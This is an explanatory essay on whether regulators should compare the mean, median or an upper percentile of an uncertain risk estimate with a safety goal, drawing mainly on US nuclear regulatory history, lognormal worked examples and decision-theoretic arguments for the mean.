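# Mean, median or upper percentile: which risk estimate to compare with a safety goal

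## What mean, median and upper percentile say about an uncertain risk

A safety goal is a stated number that an estimated risk should not exceed. Nuclear regulators, environmental agencies and reliability engineers all use such numbers. For a disaster that has seldom or never happened, there is little data, so the estimate is usually a spread of possible values, some more credible than others. Someone then has to choose which value to compare with the goal: the average, the middle value, a high value that the truth probably does not exceed, or the worst value that anyone can defend. This choice is an old one in reactor safety, and it now comes up for artificial intelligence as well. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) attributes most of the uncertainty about AI risk to incomplete knowledge and sketches a scheme in which regulators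 compare modelled risks with preset thresholds.

With the same evidence, a system can meet or miss a safety goal depending on which estimate is used. Suppose a system much like a nuclear reactor has a goal that the chance of a severe accident should be at most 2 in 100,000 per year. The analyst's median estimate is 1 in 100,000, with a 5% chance that the true figure is more than ten times higher and a 5% chance that it is more than ten times lower. The median is half the goal. The mean, which averages the possible values weighted by their probability, is about a third above the goal. The 95th percentile, the value she is 95% sure the true figure does not exceed, is five times the goal.

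### Chance and lack of knowledge

Even someone who knew the accident frequency exactly could not tell whether an accident would happen next year. Engineers call this chance variation aleatory uncertainty and describe it with a probability or a frequency. The analyst in the example also does not know the frequency, and that lack of knowledge is epistemic uncertainty. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission manual *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) gives a practical test for distinguishing the two, which is that learning more about the plant cannot reduce the aleatory part.

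Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, gave the split a form that an analyst can calculate with. They reserve the word "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, including trials that nobody will ever run, and "probability" for a degree of confidence. Their illustration is a coin. Asked for the probability of heads on the next toss, a person answers with one number. Asked what share of the next 10,000 tosses will come up heads, a person who does not know whether the coin is fair has to answer with a curve, high over the shares that seem credible and low over the rest. Kaplan and Garrick call this curve a "probability of frequency". It contains the answer to the simpler question, because weighting every possible frequency φ by its probability density p(φ) and adding up gives the probability of heads on the next toss:

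probability of heads = ∫ φ p(φ) dφ

The same reasoning applies to the reactor. Running the plant for millions of years and counting the years with an accident would give a frequency. Nobody has done this, so the analyst has only a distribution of belief about the result, called the epistemic distribution. Its mean is her probability of an accident next year. Its percentiles express her confidence. If the 90th percentile is 6 in 100,000, she is 90% confident that the frequency is no higher than that.

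Modellers have some choice in how much uncertainty they attribute to chance and how much to lack of knowledge, which is called epistemic uncertainty. A panel of the National Academies, reviewing methods for estimating earthquake hazard, considered a site in the eastern United States. An analyst there can treat earthquakes as striking at random over a region, or can model individual faults whose number, position and state of stress are unknown. Far more of the uncertainty is epistemic in the fault model. The panel expected the total uncertainty and the calculated mean hazard to be about the same either way. An upper percentile of the epistemic distribution can differ between the two models, because it depends on how much of the uncertainty the analyst classifies as epistemic.

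Variation between sites or people is distinct from epistemic uncertainty. The reactors in a fleet differ, and a curve showing how accident frequency varies across the fleet has its own percentiles. One plant in twenty has an accident frequency above the fleet's 95th percentile, whereas the 95th percentile of the epistemic distribution for a single plant is the value that its frequency has a 5% chance of exceeding. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, groups population variability with frequency, as something that exists in the world and that a survey could in principle measure. Kaplan and Garrick describe a two-stage method that connects the two curves. The records of similar plants yield a variability curve, which serves as the starting belief about one particular plant, since nobody yet knows where in the fleet it belongs. Analysts then use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising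 a belief in the light of evidence, to update this belief with the plant's own operating record.

An epistemic distribution also tends to leave out some of the epistemic uncertainty. Reactor analysts derive theirs from a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model that combines the frequencies of accident sequences with their consequences. Drouin and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about the model's inputs, such as component failure rates, from uncertainty about how to model something, such as the behaviour of pump seals when cooling fails, and from uncertainty about what the model leaves out. Analysts routinely put probability distributions on the inputs. For a modelling question, they typically pick one approach and check how much the result changes under another. For known omissions, they either extend the model or run a bounding calculation. So a 95th percentile from a PRA usually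 depends on the assumption that the chosen models are right and the list of accidents is complete. Kaplan and Garrick wanted to add a separate entry to the list for accidents nobody had thought of, with a probability based on the fact that none had happened yet.

### Reading one number off the spread

The mean estimate is the average of the epistemic distribution, with each value weighted by its credibility. The median estimate is the value that the true risk is judged equally likely to lie above or below. An upper percentile is a value that the true risk is judged unlikely to exceed. The usual choice is the 95th, which leaves a 5% chance that the true risk is higher.

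For a rare risk analysts often draw the distribution as a lognormal, which means that the logarithm of the risk follows the familiar bell curve. Britton, Al Hassan and Ring, in *Uncertainty Estimation Cheat Sheet for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a NASA paper, recommend it for failure rates because it allows only positive values and has a long tail to the right. On a lognormal, "ten times higher" is exactly as likely as "ten times lower". Its width is commonly given as an error factor, the 95th percentile divided by the median, which equals the median divided by the 5th percentile. An error factor of 1 would mean certainty. If σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the risk, then:

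- mean = median × exp(σ²/2)
- 95th percentile = median × exp(1.645σ)
- error factor = exp(1.645σ), so σ = ln(error factor) / 1.645

The analyst in the example has a median of 1 in 100,000 and an error factor of 10. That gives σ = 2.303 / 1.645, or about 1.40. Half of σ² is 0.98, and exp(0.98) is about 2.7, so the mean is 2.7 in 100,000. The 95th percentile is 10 in 100,000. The median is below the goal of 2 in 100,000, but the mean and the 95th percentile are above it. Under the same distribution, there is about a 31% chance that the true frequency is above the goal, which none of the three comparisons shows.

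The mean is higher than the median because the spread is lopsided in ordinary units. The true risk is as likely to be ten times higher than the median as ten times lower, but the higher value adds 9 times the median while the lower one subtracts only 0.9 times the median.

The mean's percentile depends only on the width of the distribution. The logarithm of the mean is σ²/2, or σ/2 standard deviations, above the logarithm of the median. The mean is therefore at percentile Φ(σ/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a number of standard deviations into a percentile. For σ = 1.40 that is Φ(0.70), about the 76th percentile. The mean's percentile rises with σ and reaches the 95th when σ/2 = 1.645, which corresponds to an error factor of about 224. Beyond that width the mean is higher than the 95th percentile.

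In the table, the median stays at 1 in 100,000 per year while the distribution widens. All risks are given per 100,000 per year, so the goal appears as 2.

| Error factor | Mean | Percentile at which the mean lies | 95th percentile | Mean, counting values above certainty as certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.25 | 63rd | 3 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 76th | 10 | 2.7 |
| 30 | 8.5 | 85th | 30 | 8.5 |
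| 100 | 50 | 92nd | 100 | 48 |
| 224 | 224 | 95th | 224 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 6,800 | 98th | 1,000 | 800 |

The last column is there because a probability cannot exceed 1, but a lognormal has no upper limit. (A rate can exceed 1, since a minor fault may occur several times a year. The formula 1 − exp(−λT) converts a rate λ over a time T into the probability of at least one event, which stays below 1.) At an error factor of 10, the part of the distribution above 1 is negligible. At 1,000, only about 0.3% of the distribution lies above 1, but it contributes about 93% of the mean. An analyst with a distribution this wide has to cap it. Counting everything above 1 as exactly 1 lowers the mean from 6,800 to about 800, which is below the 95th percentile. With a median of 1 in 100,000, the capped mean stays below the 95th percentile at every width.

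With a lower median there is more room under the cap, and the crossing survives. Suppose the median is 1 in 100 million and the error factor 1,000. The 95th percentile is then 1 in 100,000, comfortably inside the goal, and the mean, even after capping, is about 4.5 in 100,000, more than twice the goal. A case with just two possibilities shows why. An analyst is 96% sure that the annual risk is 1 in a million, and gives the remaining 4% to a flaw that would make it 1 in 1,000. The 95th percentile is 1 in a million, because the flaw falls entirely within the 5% that the percentile ignores. The mean is 4.1 in 100,000, nearly all of it from the flaw. It would be wrong, then, to treat the mean as always the less cautious choice. An upper percentile is indifferent to how bad things get beyond it, whereas the mean counts every value in proportion to its size. (Whether that is a reason to prefer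 the mean is a question for decision theory.)

### How much the mean depends on the width

The mean is therefore only as reliable as the analyst's estimate of her own uncertainty. Britton and colleagues warn that experts asked for their 5th and 95th percentiles tend to give values closer to their 25th and 75th, especially for rare events. If that had happened in the reactor example, the range from a tenth of the median to ten times the median would cover only the middle half of the distribution. σ would then be 3.4 instead of 1.4, and the true error factor would be about 275. The median would not change, but the mean, after capping, would rise about 75-fold, from 2.7 to about 200 in 100,000.

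When a contractor supplies a single failure rate, an analyst who draws a distribution around it must decide whether the rate is a mean or a median. Britton and colleagues use the example of 50 failures per million hours. If the analyst treats this as the mean, widening the error factor from 3 to 9 lowers the median from 40 to about 20, so admitting more uncertainty shifts most of the distribution towards lower failure rates. If she treats it as the median, the same widening raises the mean from 62 to 122. When they compare a proven component with a redundant pair of less reliable ones, this choice also determines which design has the lower estimated risk. They report that aerospace analysts typically hold the mean fixed, often without a strong rationale. They recommend holding the median fixed, which seems the better default when nobody knows what the supplier meant, because greater uncertainty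 then raises the mean.

The width of the uncertainty also affects the mean. Suppose an accident requires two identical valves to fail, and both failure rates are estimated from the same data. If the true rate is higher than the analyst thinks, it is higher for both valves. Squaring the mean rate ignores this and, with an error factor of 10, gives a result about seven times too low. Drouin and colleagues call this effect the state-of-knowledge correlation and treat it as the main way in which uncertain inputs affect a mean. The correlation does not affect the median, because the median of the product is the square of the median rate.

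### A goal and its rule belong together

Kaplan and Garrick would have objected to comparing a single number with a safety goal. They held that one number is not enough to convey a risk, and that a risk can be judged acceptable or unacceptable only together with the costs and benefits of the option it comes with. They would rather show a decision-maker the full risk curves for two designs and ask whether the safer one is worth its extra price. That is a fair way to choose between designs, but a regulator with a numerical goal still has to decide which number to compare with it.

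The choice of estimate can change how strict a safety goal is more than revising the goal would. At an error factor of 10, a limit of 2 in 100,000 allows a median risk of up to 2 in 100,000 if the test uses the median, 0.75 in 100,000 if it uses the mean, and 0.2 in 100,000 if it uses the 95th percentile.

A safety goal with a lower numerical limit is not necessarily stricter. If one agency limits the median risk to 1 in 100,000 and another limits the 95th percentile to 5 in 100,000, which limit is stricter depends on the system's error factor. For a system with an error factor of 10, the second limit is stricter because it allows a median of at most 0.5 in 100,000. For a well-understood system with an error factor of 2, the first is stricter because the second allows a median of up to 2.5 in 100,000. The two are equally strict only at an error factor of 5. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission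 avoids this ambiguity in many of its acceptance guidelines by specifying the mean as the figure to compare.

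## Why the US nuclear regulator compares mean risk with its safety goals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted mean estimates in August 1986, in the policy statement that set its safety goals for nuclear power plants. Its advisers had used averages in a first draft of such goals six years earlier. Before that, the agency hardly needed a rule for choosing an estimate, because it did not calculate the risk of a reactor as a whole. Regulators made pessimistic assumptions about a few hypothetical accidents and calculated an upper bound on the harm to the public. According to NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history, nobody had a method for quantifying the safety of the common type of US reactor until the Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

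A few numerical limits had been proposed by then. In 1973 the staff of the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, suggested that a serious accident should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. In 1976 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert panel that reviews the agency's work, gave Congress the same figure for an accident with consequences like those of a mid-sized airliner crash. A limit stated this way doesn't specify whether the mean, the median or an upper percentile of the estimated risk has to meet it.

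### Averages in the first drafts

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the advisory committee urged the NRC to set numerical goals, and in October 1980 it sent the Commission a trial set. Most of the limits came in pairs, with an upper figure beyond which a risk would be unacceptable and a lower figure to aim for. The committee expected the estimates to be very uncertain and independent analysts to disagree substantially about the same risk. It therefore applied the limits to expected values, or mean estimates, reasoning that an expected value is a weighted average of the possible probabilities and so reflects some of the uncertainty about them.

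The committee did not rely entirely on the mean. It set one limit on the frequency of fuel damage and another on the chance of a large release of radioactive material once the fuel had melted. Sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures made it difficult to show with very high confidence that large-scale melting was much rarer than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. With a separate limit on releases, public safety would not depend entirely on that estimate.

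The committee also gave more weight to deaths in a single large accident than to the same number of deaths spread over many small ones. The 1980 draft therefore reflects an aversion to large disasters, but very little aversion to uncertainty about the risk itself, because it averages over the epistemic distribution.

The nuclear industry's proposal also used the mean. In May 1981 the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, suggested that the most exposed neighbour of a plant should face an added risk of death below 1 in 100,000 per year, and that accidents should cause fewer than 0.1 deaths per year for each 1,000 megawatts of capacity. It specified both limits as mean values and said that higher limits would suit more conservative estimates. With an error factor of 10, the equivalent limit on the 95th percentile of individual risk would be about 3.8 in 100,000 per year.

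Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, wanted to put the allowance for uncertainty into the goal itself. He proposed an upper bound on acceptable risk of 1 in 10,000 per person per year, about the level of the routine risks that people accept, and a design target at least a thousand times lower to leave a margin for error. With a margin that large, the choice between a mean and a 95th percentile matters much less. The 95th percentile of a lognormal distribution is at most about four times the mean, though the mean is the larger of the two if the distribution is wide enough. The drawback of Starr's approach is that designers have to meet a very demanding target even for risks that they understand well.

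Voin Joksimovic and L. F. O'Donnell, two engineers at the reactor company General Atomic, sorted accidents by how likely they were to happen at all during the whole US nuclear programme. An accident with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year had a 50% chance of happening, and one with a frequency below 1 in a million was 99% certain not to happen. (The figures fit a programme of roughly 7,000 reactor-years.) These percentages look like confidence levels, but they describe the chance of an accident when its frequency is taken as known. An analyst can be 99% certain that an accident will not happen, given her estimate of its frequency, and have very little confidence in the estimate.

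### The 1986 policy statement

The Commission proposed its own goals in 1982 and revised them in 1983 for a two-year trial. During the trial, the staff compared some earlier regulatory decisions with the goals and found them generally consistent. According to the NRC history, this finding depended partly on how one viewed the quantitative uncertainties. In July 1985, the advisory committee asked for more attention to an objective of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for mean core-melt frequency.

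The final statement has two qualitative goals. Nuclear plants should add no significant risk to the life and health of individuals, and the risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of generating electricity by competing technologies, without adding significantly to other societal risks. Two numerical health objectives serve to judge whether plants achieve this:

- For an average person living within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. Americans' yearly risk of accidental death was about 5 in 10,000, so the usual numerical equivalent is 5 in 10 million per year.
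- For the population within ten miles, the risk of death from cancer caused by the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. That background risk was about 2 in 1,000 per year, so the usual equivalent is 2 in a million per year.

The Commission adopted mean estimates for both objectives, reasoning that the mean is customary in cost-benefit analysis and is the correct measure for comparing mortality risks.

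In cost-benefit analysis, the cost of a safety improvement is an expected value, so only the mean estimate of its benefit is directly comparable. In the 1983 trial, the Commission valued safety improvements at $1,000 for each person-rem of radiation dose averted. (A person-rem is a dose of one rem to one person.) Suppose a modification would avert 1,000 person-rem over the life of a plant on a mean estimate, with an error factor of 10. Its benefit is then worth $1 million on the mean, about $380,000 on the median and about $3.8 million on the 95th percentile. If the modification costs $2 million, an analyst who uses the 95th percentile approves it and one who uses the mean does not.

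The Commission justified the mean by its use in cost-benefit calculations, but it had removed the numerical cost-benefit criterion from the final statement of the safety goals. This makes the justification weaker than it looks. The NRC still weighed costs against benefits when it considered new requirements for existing plants, though, and using the mean for both purposes is convenient.

The reason from mortality comparisons goes further. The background death rates in the two objectives are averages over a large population, and vital statistics establish them so precisely that their mean and median are practically the same. The reactor's side of the comparison is the uncertain one. A neighbour's probability of being killed by the plant next year is the mean of the epistemic distribution, by the calculation that Kaplan and Garrick illustrated with a coin, and the mean is also what an analyst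 multiplies by the number of neighbours to get the expected number of deaths. A median would compare an average death rate with something that is not one. The Commission stated the conclusion without a derivation. (The formal argument belongs to decision theory and has limits of its own.)

The mean is a definite point of the risk distribution, but the limit the Commission compares it with was a matter of judgement, so the comparison is less precise than it may seem. The Commission chose 0.1% because it was low enough that people near a plant would have no special concern, and it said that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant.

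The Commission also said in its statement that the mean does not resolve the uncertainties about how a core melts, how radioactive material escapes from it, and how a containment building holds up under the load, all of which were areas with little experience to draw on. Analysts were to run sensitivity studies, which change one assumption at a time, and report how far the result moved and which scientific or engineering assumptions were responsible. Where the decision required it, they were to support the probabilities with deterministic arguments about whether the plant could withstand an assumed accident, however unlikely. The Commission also kept defence in depth, the practice of providing several layers of protection so that safety does not depend on any one of them.

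It proposed another numerical guideline for the staff to examine, again as a mean: the overall frequency of a large radioactive release should be below 1 in a million per reactor-year. The staff later concluded that any such guideline they could develop would be significantly stricter than the two health objectives, and the Commission let the work lapse in 1993.

### Confidence of at least 90 percent

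Commissioner Frederick Bernthal concurred in the 1986 statement but asked in separate views for at least 90% confidence. The mean does not correspond to a fixed level of confidence, because its percentile depends on the width of the distribution. With an error factor of 10, a plant whose mean risk is at the limit has a 24% chance of being above it, so the mean alone is not enough to show that the goal has very probably been met.

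Requiring 90 percent confidence that a plant meets the limit means comparing the 90th percentile of the epistemic distribution of its risk with that limit. For example, a plant's risk of prompt death to a nearby resident might have a median of 1 in 10 million per year and an error factor of 10. The mean is then 2.7 in 10 million, well within the objective of 5 in 10 million, but the plant fails the 90 percent confidence test because the 90th percentile is 6 in 10 million.

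The two rules are closer than this example may suggest. On a lognormal distribution, the 90th percentile is at most about 2.3 times the mean. The ratio peaks at an error factor of about 8 and then falls, and above an error factor of about 68 the mean exceeds the percentile. For plants with ordinary uncertainty, Bernthal's 90 percent rule would have been roughly equivalent to halving the limits. For the least understood risks, it would have been more lenient than using the mean, so it would be less useful than its wording suggests to a regulator concerned mainly with poorly understood accidents.

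In March 1986, five months before the final statement, the advisory committee complained more broadly that a staff memorandum on the policy lacked "appropriate guidance for including uncertainties in decision making". The committee approved of using best estimates instead of conservative ones, provided that analysts displayed the uncertainties, assumptions and omissions in full. It said that how to use such uncertain information in a particular decision had yet to be determined.

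In its August answer, the Commission chose the mean for comparison with the objectives and told analysts to study and display the rest of the uncertainty. It did not say how wide a spread, or how sensitive a result, should change a decision when the mean is acceptable. The committee returned to the point in May 1987. It listed poor data, imperfect understanding of physical phenomena and inevitable incompleteness among the limits of risk analysis, and told the NRC staff to build enough margin into the regulations to allow for them.

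### How the rule works for an operating plant

The health objectives are hard to apply directly to a plant because an analyst has to trace each accident from the reactor, through the containment and the weather, to deaths nearby. NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, therefore substitutes the frequency of core damage for the cancer risk and the frequency of a large early release for the risk of prompt death. A release is early if it reaches the public before emergency measures can protect them.

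The usual limits are 1 in 10,000 per year for core damage and 1 in 100,000 per year for a large early release. Dividing the health objectives by these limits gives the assumptions behind substituting the limits for the objectives. A plant that meets the core damage limit also meets the cancer objective if core damage gives a person in the surrounding population no more than a 2% chance of a fatal cancer. A plant that meets the release limit also meets the prompt-death objective if a large early release gives a nearby resident no more than a 5% chance of prompt death.

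Regulatory Guide 1.174 applies when the owner of a plant asks to change the terms on which the NRC licensed it, for instance by testing some valves less often. The owner calculates the frequencies with and without the change, using a PRA. What happens next depends on the increase and, for all but very small increases, on the total:

| Response to a proposed increase | Core damage frequency, per reactor-year | Large early release frequency, per reactor-year |
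|---|---|---|
| Normally not considered | Increase above 1 in 100,000 | Increase above 1 in 1 million |
| Considered if the total is below a limit | Increase between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 100,000; total below 1 in 10,000 | Increase between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 1 million; total below 1 in 100,000 |
| Considered without a calculation of the total | Increase below 1 in 1 million | Increase below 1 in 10 million |

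The staff says it compares these limits with mean values because of how it developed them. It derived them from health objectives that the Commission had defined for means, so comparing them with a 95th percentile would in effect make them stricter.

The mean also has the practical advantage that means can be added and subtracted, though the NRC does not base its argument on this. A plant's mean core damage frequency is the sum of the means for pipe breaks, fires, earthquakes and everything else in the model, and the mean increase from a change is the mean after it minus the mean before it. Percentiles cannot be combined this way. If two independent hazards each have a median of 1 in 100,000 and an error factor of 10, their 95th percentiles add up to 20 in 100,000, but the 95th percentile of the combined frequency is about 17.5 in 100,000. A regulator who limited the 95th percentile of an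 increase would have to ask for a new uncertainty calculation for every change, because subtracting one percentile from another would not give the right answer.

The staff deliberately blurs the boundaries in the guide. It draws them on a chart with shading that darkens gradually towards the unacceptable region, and it treats the numbers as indicative. The nearer a request lies to a boundary, the more closely the NRC examines the analysis behind it. An owner whose result falls slightly on the wrong side can still argue that the change has benefits that the model leaves out. Blurred boundaries make sense because the inputs are so uncertain that means of 0.9 and 1.1 in 100,000 are not evidence of a real difference between two plants.

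Meeting the numerical limits on risk is also only one of five conditions. A change must comply with existing regulations (unless the owner is asking for an exemption), preserve defence in depth, keep sufficient safety margins, increase risk by no more than a small amount, and be monitored for its effects. The NRC guide describes this policy as more restrictive than the agency could have adopted, and gives uncertainty as one of the reasons. It states that reactors should normally run at a "prudent margin" above adequate protection, the level of safety that the law requires regardless of cost.

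The safety goals are an example of that margin, so less depends on the accuracy of the mean. A plant does not break the law merely by exceeding a safety goal. *Modifications to the Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers 1999), a paper by the head of the NRC staff to the commissioners, describes three tiers of regulation. If a plant falls short of adequate protection, the NRC requires improvements regardless of cost. If it provides adequate protection but does not meet the goals, the NRC requires only improvements that are worth their cost. If it is already safer than the goals, further requirements would not be justified. When an estimated mean is somewhat too low, the NRC will therefore probably forgo an improvement that would have been worth its cost. An agency whose only limit separates lawful from unlawful operation has more reason to want an upper percentile.

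### Uncertainties outside the mean

The mean in these comparisons covers fewer uncertainties than the mean in the Commission's argument about mortality. It averages only over the uncertain inputs to the PRA and over modelling questions whose alternatives the analysts have weighted and included in the model. The staff considers the mean adequate for uncertain inputs. For everything else, it sees no equally formal method and relies on judgement alongside the usual sensitivity studies and bounding calculations.

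Averaging over competing models can give a very different mean from using the favored model alone. Suppose analysts give 90% probability to a model in which the mean core damage frequency is 3 in 100,000 per year, and 10% to another in which it is 100 in 100,000. The average over both models is about 13 in 100,000, which is above the limit of 10 in 100,000. Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, the plant's owner may instead report the first model's mean, with a sensitivity study showing the second's. If the second model is reasonable and would put the result over a limit, the owner has to explain why the NRC should not rely on it or take action to address it. The decision then depends on how probable a reviewer thinks the second model is, and nobody has to record that judgment.

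There is something to be said for this. Weights on rival physical models are often little better than guesses, and a single average would hide which assumption was responsible for the result. But someone who defends the NRC's practice by saying that the mean is a neighbour's true probability of death is defending a figure that the agency seldom calculates. (Earthquake analysts do put weights on rival models, and they have argued about means and percentiles for decades.)

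When uncertainty leaves a request too close to a limit, or over it, Drouin and colleagues say the owner can narrow the request, refine the PRA, or add compensating measures and monitor performance. Monitoring can help even if the estimate is wrong, because it may reveal that a component fails more often than the analysts assumed.

The NRC staff recommended that the commissioners change the safety goal policy statement. Travers told the commissioners that the goals accounted for uncertainty only implicitly, by using the mean, and proposed an amendment stating clearly that safety decisions must consider every type of uncertainty, including modelling questions and omissions. Travers (2001) submitted a complete revised statement in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*. However, the 2018 edition of Regulatory Guide 1.174 still refers to the August 1986 policy statement.

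### Two pumps and one failure probability

A PRA does not automatically produce a mean risk. If an analyst enters the mean failure probability of every component and runs the model once, the result can be much lower than the true mean. The cause is the state-of-knowledge correlation, which also appeared in the earlier example of two valves with one uncertain failure rate.

Two identical pumps show where the shortfall comes from. Suppose the probability p that a pump fails to start is either 1% or 9%, and the analyst thinks both equally likely. The mean is 5%, and its square is 0.25%. But the pumps are identical, so either both have a failure probability of 1% or both have 9%. The probability that both fail is 0.01% in the good case and 0.81% in the bad one, and the average of these is 0.41%. In general,

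mean of p² = (mean of p)² + variance of p

so the square of the mean is too low by exactly the variance of the epistemic distribution.

With a lognormal distribution and an error factor of 10, the variance dominates. Let the median of p be 1 in 1,000, so that σ is 1.40, as in the reactor example of the previous section. Then:

- mean of p = 2.7 in 1,000
- square of the mean = 7.1 in 1 million
- mean of p² = square of the mean × exp(σ²) = 7.1 in 1 million × 7.1 = 50 in 1 million

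The factor of about seven is the same as for the two valves. With three identical pumps, it rises to about 300, even with the failure probability capped at 1.

A factor of seven can change a licensing decision. For example, a proposed change might create one new way to damage the core, in which the plant calls on both pumps once a year and the core is damaged if neither starts. Without the correlation, core damage frequency rises by 7.1 in a million per year, and the NRC would consider the request if total core damage frequency is low enough. With the correlation, it rises by 50 in a million per year, five times the level above which the NRC would not normally consider the request.

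This effect is separate from common-cause failure, in which a single event such as a flood or a maintenance error disables both pumps. Here the pumps fail independently, but the analyst's uncertainty about one also applies to the other. Better data would reduce the effect without any change to the plant.

Analysts usually solve this problem by simulation. The computer draws one value of p from the epistemic distribution, uses it for both pumps, and calculates the core damage frequency. It repeats this thousands of times, drawing a new value each time, and the average of the results is the mean that the regulatory guide calls for. An analyst who draws a separate value for each pump still gets the wrong answer. The NRC lets an owner skip the full calculation if the owner shows that the correlation is unimportant, for example because few of the main accident sequences involve several components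 that share a failure rate.

A regulator who used the 95th percentile would have the same problem. For the two pumps, the correct 95th percentile is 100 in 1 million, but an analyst who treated their failure probabilities as unrelated would get about 26 in 1 million. The median is 1 in 1 million either way, but only because it is unaffected by the most important possibility here, that both pumps are much worse than expected.

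### Means and 95th percentiles for advanced reactors

The limits on core damage fit the water-cooled reactors that generate nearly all US nuclear power. "Core damage" has no clear meaning for some newer designs, which use molten salt as a fuel or fuel particles meant to withstand any credible accident. NEI 18-04, a 2019 licensing guide from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, therefore evaluates accidents by the radiation dose they would cause at the edge of the site. The NRC endorsed the method in 2020.

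Under NEI 18-04, the designer plots the mean frequency and mean dose of each type of accident on a chart and compares the point with a target line that permits larger doses only at lower frequencies. The designer also calculates the 5th and 95th percentiles of frequency and dose for specific purposes.

One use is in classifying accidents. The method treats accidents with a mean frequency between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as design-basis events, which the plant's safety equipment has to handle, and rarer ones, down to 5 in 10 million, as beyond the design basis. If an accident's uncertainty band crosses a boundary, the designer evaluates the accident in both classes. For example, an accident with a mean frequency of 5 in 100,000 and an error factor of 10 is beyond the design basis by its mean, but its 95th percentile is about 19 in 100,000, so the designer must also evaluate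 it as a design-basis event.

Upper percentiles also determine which accidents receive closer attention. An accident is "risk-significant" if its 95th percentile frequency and dose bring it within 1% of the target line and the dose is more than trivial. The designer analyses design-basis accidents on the assumption that only safety-grade equipment works, and the 95th percentile of the dose must stay within the regulatory limit of 25 rem. For the plant as a whole, however, NEI 18-04 compares the total mean risk with the two existing health objectives, 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million per year.

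This answers the advisory committee's 1986 complaint more definitely than the policy statement did. The mean is used to judge whether the total risk is acceptable, and the 95th percentile affects which accidents the plant must be able to handle and how carefully the designer treats them. A wide uncertainty band therefore has consequences even when every mean is well within its limit. But the percentiles are only as good as the PRA behind them, and a PRA for a reactor type that nobody has operated is based on very little failure data.

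The NRC has also been writing Part 53, a separate set of regulations for new reactor types. The version it proposed in October 2024 does not include the two health objectives. Applicants would instead propose their own measures of the plant's overall risk, with corresponding limits, for the NRC to approve. An applicant who takes the measures and limits from NEI 18-04 would also use the mean. For any other measure, the applicant and the NRC would have to agree on which estimate to use as well as on the limit.

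## The decision-theoretic argument for the mean and its limits

The NRC adopted the mean in 1986 without deriving that choice. It can be derived from decision theory, starting with how a person should bet on an event when she does not know the odds.

Suppose a plant may have a hidden flaw. An analyst is 51% sure that there is none, in which case an accident next year is impossible. She is 49% sure that there is one, in which case the chance of an accident is 0.2. Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, calls the unknown chance, here 0 or 0.2, the definitive number, because she would adopt it as her own probability if she learned it. Until she does, the rules of probability allow only one figure for the accident itself:

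probability of an accident = 0.51 × 0 + 0.49 × 0.2 = 0.098

This is the mean, 9.8%. The median is zero. Howard notes that people sometimes suggest the median and rejects it as logically inconsistent.

Three bets show the inconsistency. An inspection will reveal whether the flaw exists, and a bookmaker deals with an analyst who uses the median as her probability of an accident:

- She sells him, for one cent, a ticket that pays $100 if there is an accident. By her median an accident cannot happen, so the cent is pure profit.
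- She buys from him, for $20, a ticket that also pays $100 if there is an accident, with a refund if the inspection finds no flaw. Given a flaw, the chance is 0.2, so the price is fair.
- She buys from him, for $9.80, a ticket that pays $20 if the inspection finds a flaw. She is 49% sure that it will, so this price is fair too.

If there is no flaw, she loses the $9.80 and keeps the cent. If there is a flaw, the third ticket pays her the $20 that the second one cost, and if an accident follows, the second ticket pays her the $100 that she owes on the first. She ends up $9.79 poorer whatever happens. She would be safe from a sure loss as both seller and buyer only if the first ticket were priced at $9.80, which corresponds to the mean.

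In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage reached a more general result that doesn't rely on bets with a bookmaker. He laid down conditions for consistent choice, such as the sure-thing principle: if two options have the same result in some circumstances, those circumstances should not affect the choice between them. He proved that anyone who meets all his conditions chooses as if she had one probability for each event and one utility for each outcome (a number for how good it is), and picked the option with the highest average utility. Uncertainty about a probability has no special status in this theory, because whether the flaw exists is an unknown fact about the world, just like whether the accident will happen.

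If an accident would kill N people and every death counts equally, the expected number of deaths is N times the mean probability of the accident. Two plants with the same N and the same mean therefore have the same expected deaths, however different their spreads. For a single possible accident of known size, the expected loss is the loss times the mean, whether or not loss is proportional to deaths. Proportionality matters when accidents can differ in size or happen more than once.

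The National Academies panel on earthquake hazard used a coin to argue that a decision should not depend on whether uncertainty is aleatory or epistemic. A rational person should bet the same way before a toss, when the uncertainty is all chance, and after the coin has landed out of sight, when it is all lack of knowledge. If the coin is weighted to land heads 40% of the time, the mean, median and 95th percentile of the chance of heads are all 0.4 before the toss. Once the coin has landed, the chance is either 0 or 1. The mean is still 0.4, but the median is 0 and the 95th percentile is 1.

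The spread around the mean can still affect whether to gather more information. Suppose closing the suspect plant for a year costs 5 units and an accident costs 100. The expected loss from running it is 9.8, so without further information the analyst should close it. If she inspects first, she has to close it only if she finds the flaw, at an average cost of 0.49 × 5 = 2.45. The inspection is therefore worth up to 2.55 units. An analyst who used the median would run the plant and see no reason to inspect it.

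If no inspection or study could change the choice, describing the spread in detail has no value for the decision. *When Is Uncertainty About Uncertainty Worth Characterizing?* argues that this is often true in risk assessment. Paté-Cornell (1996), in *Uncertainties in risk analysis*, distinguishes six levels at which analysts treat uncertainty and discusses when a full two-tier analysis is worth its complexity and cost.

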